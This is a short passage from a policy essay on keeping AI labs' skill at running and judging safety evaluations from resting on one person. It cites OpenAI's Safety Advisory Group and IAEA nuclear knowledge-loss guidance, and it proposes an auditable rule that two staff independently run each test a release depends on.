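Labs' own frameworks mostly describe which dangers to test for, what safeguards to use and who decides. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, review the evidence and advise on whether the safeguards are good enough. This helps preserve the skill of judging borderline results, because several people practice it, but the skill of producing those results can still be lost if the group depends on one person's tests.

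The IAEA's guide on knowledge loss in the nuclear industry isn't binding. The agency describes it as expert opinion, and each company decides whether to follow it. A binding rule for AI labs would need to be more specific than a call for adequate staff. It could require that, for every test a release depends on, at least two people have each run it without help in the past year. An auditor could check this by looking at who ran the tests and whether they reached the same conclusions, without learning how the tests work.
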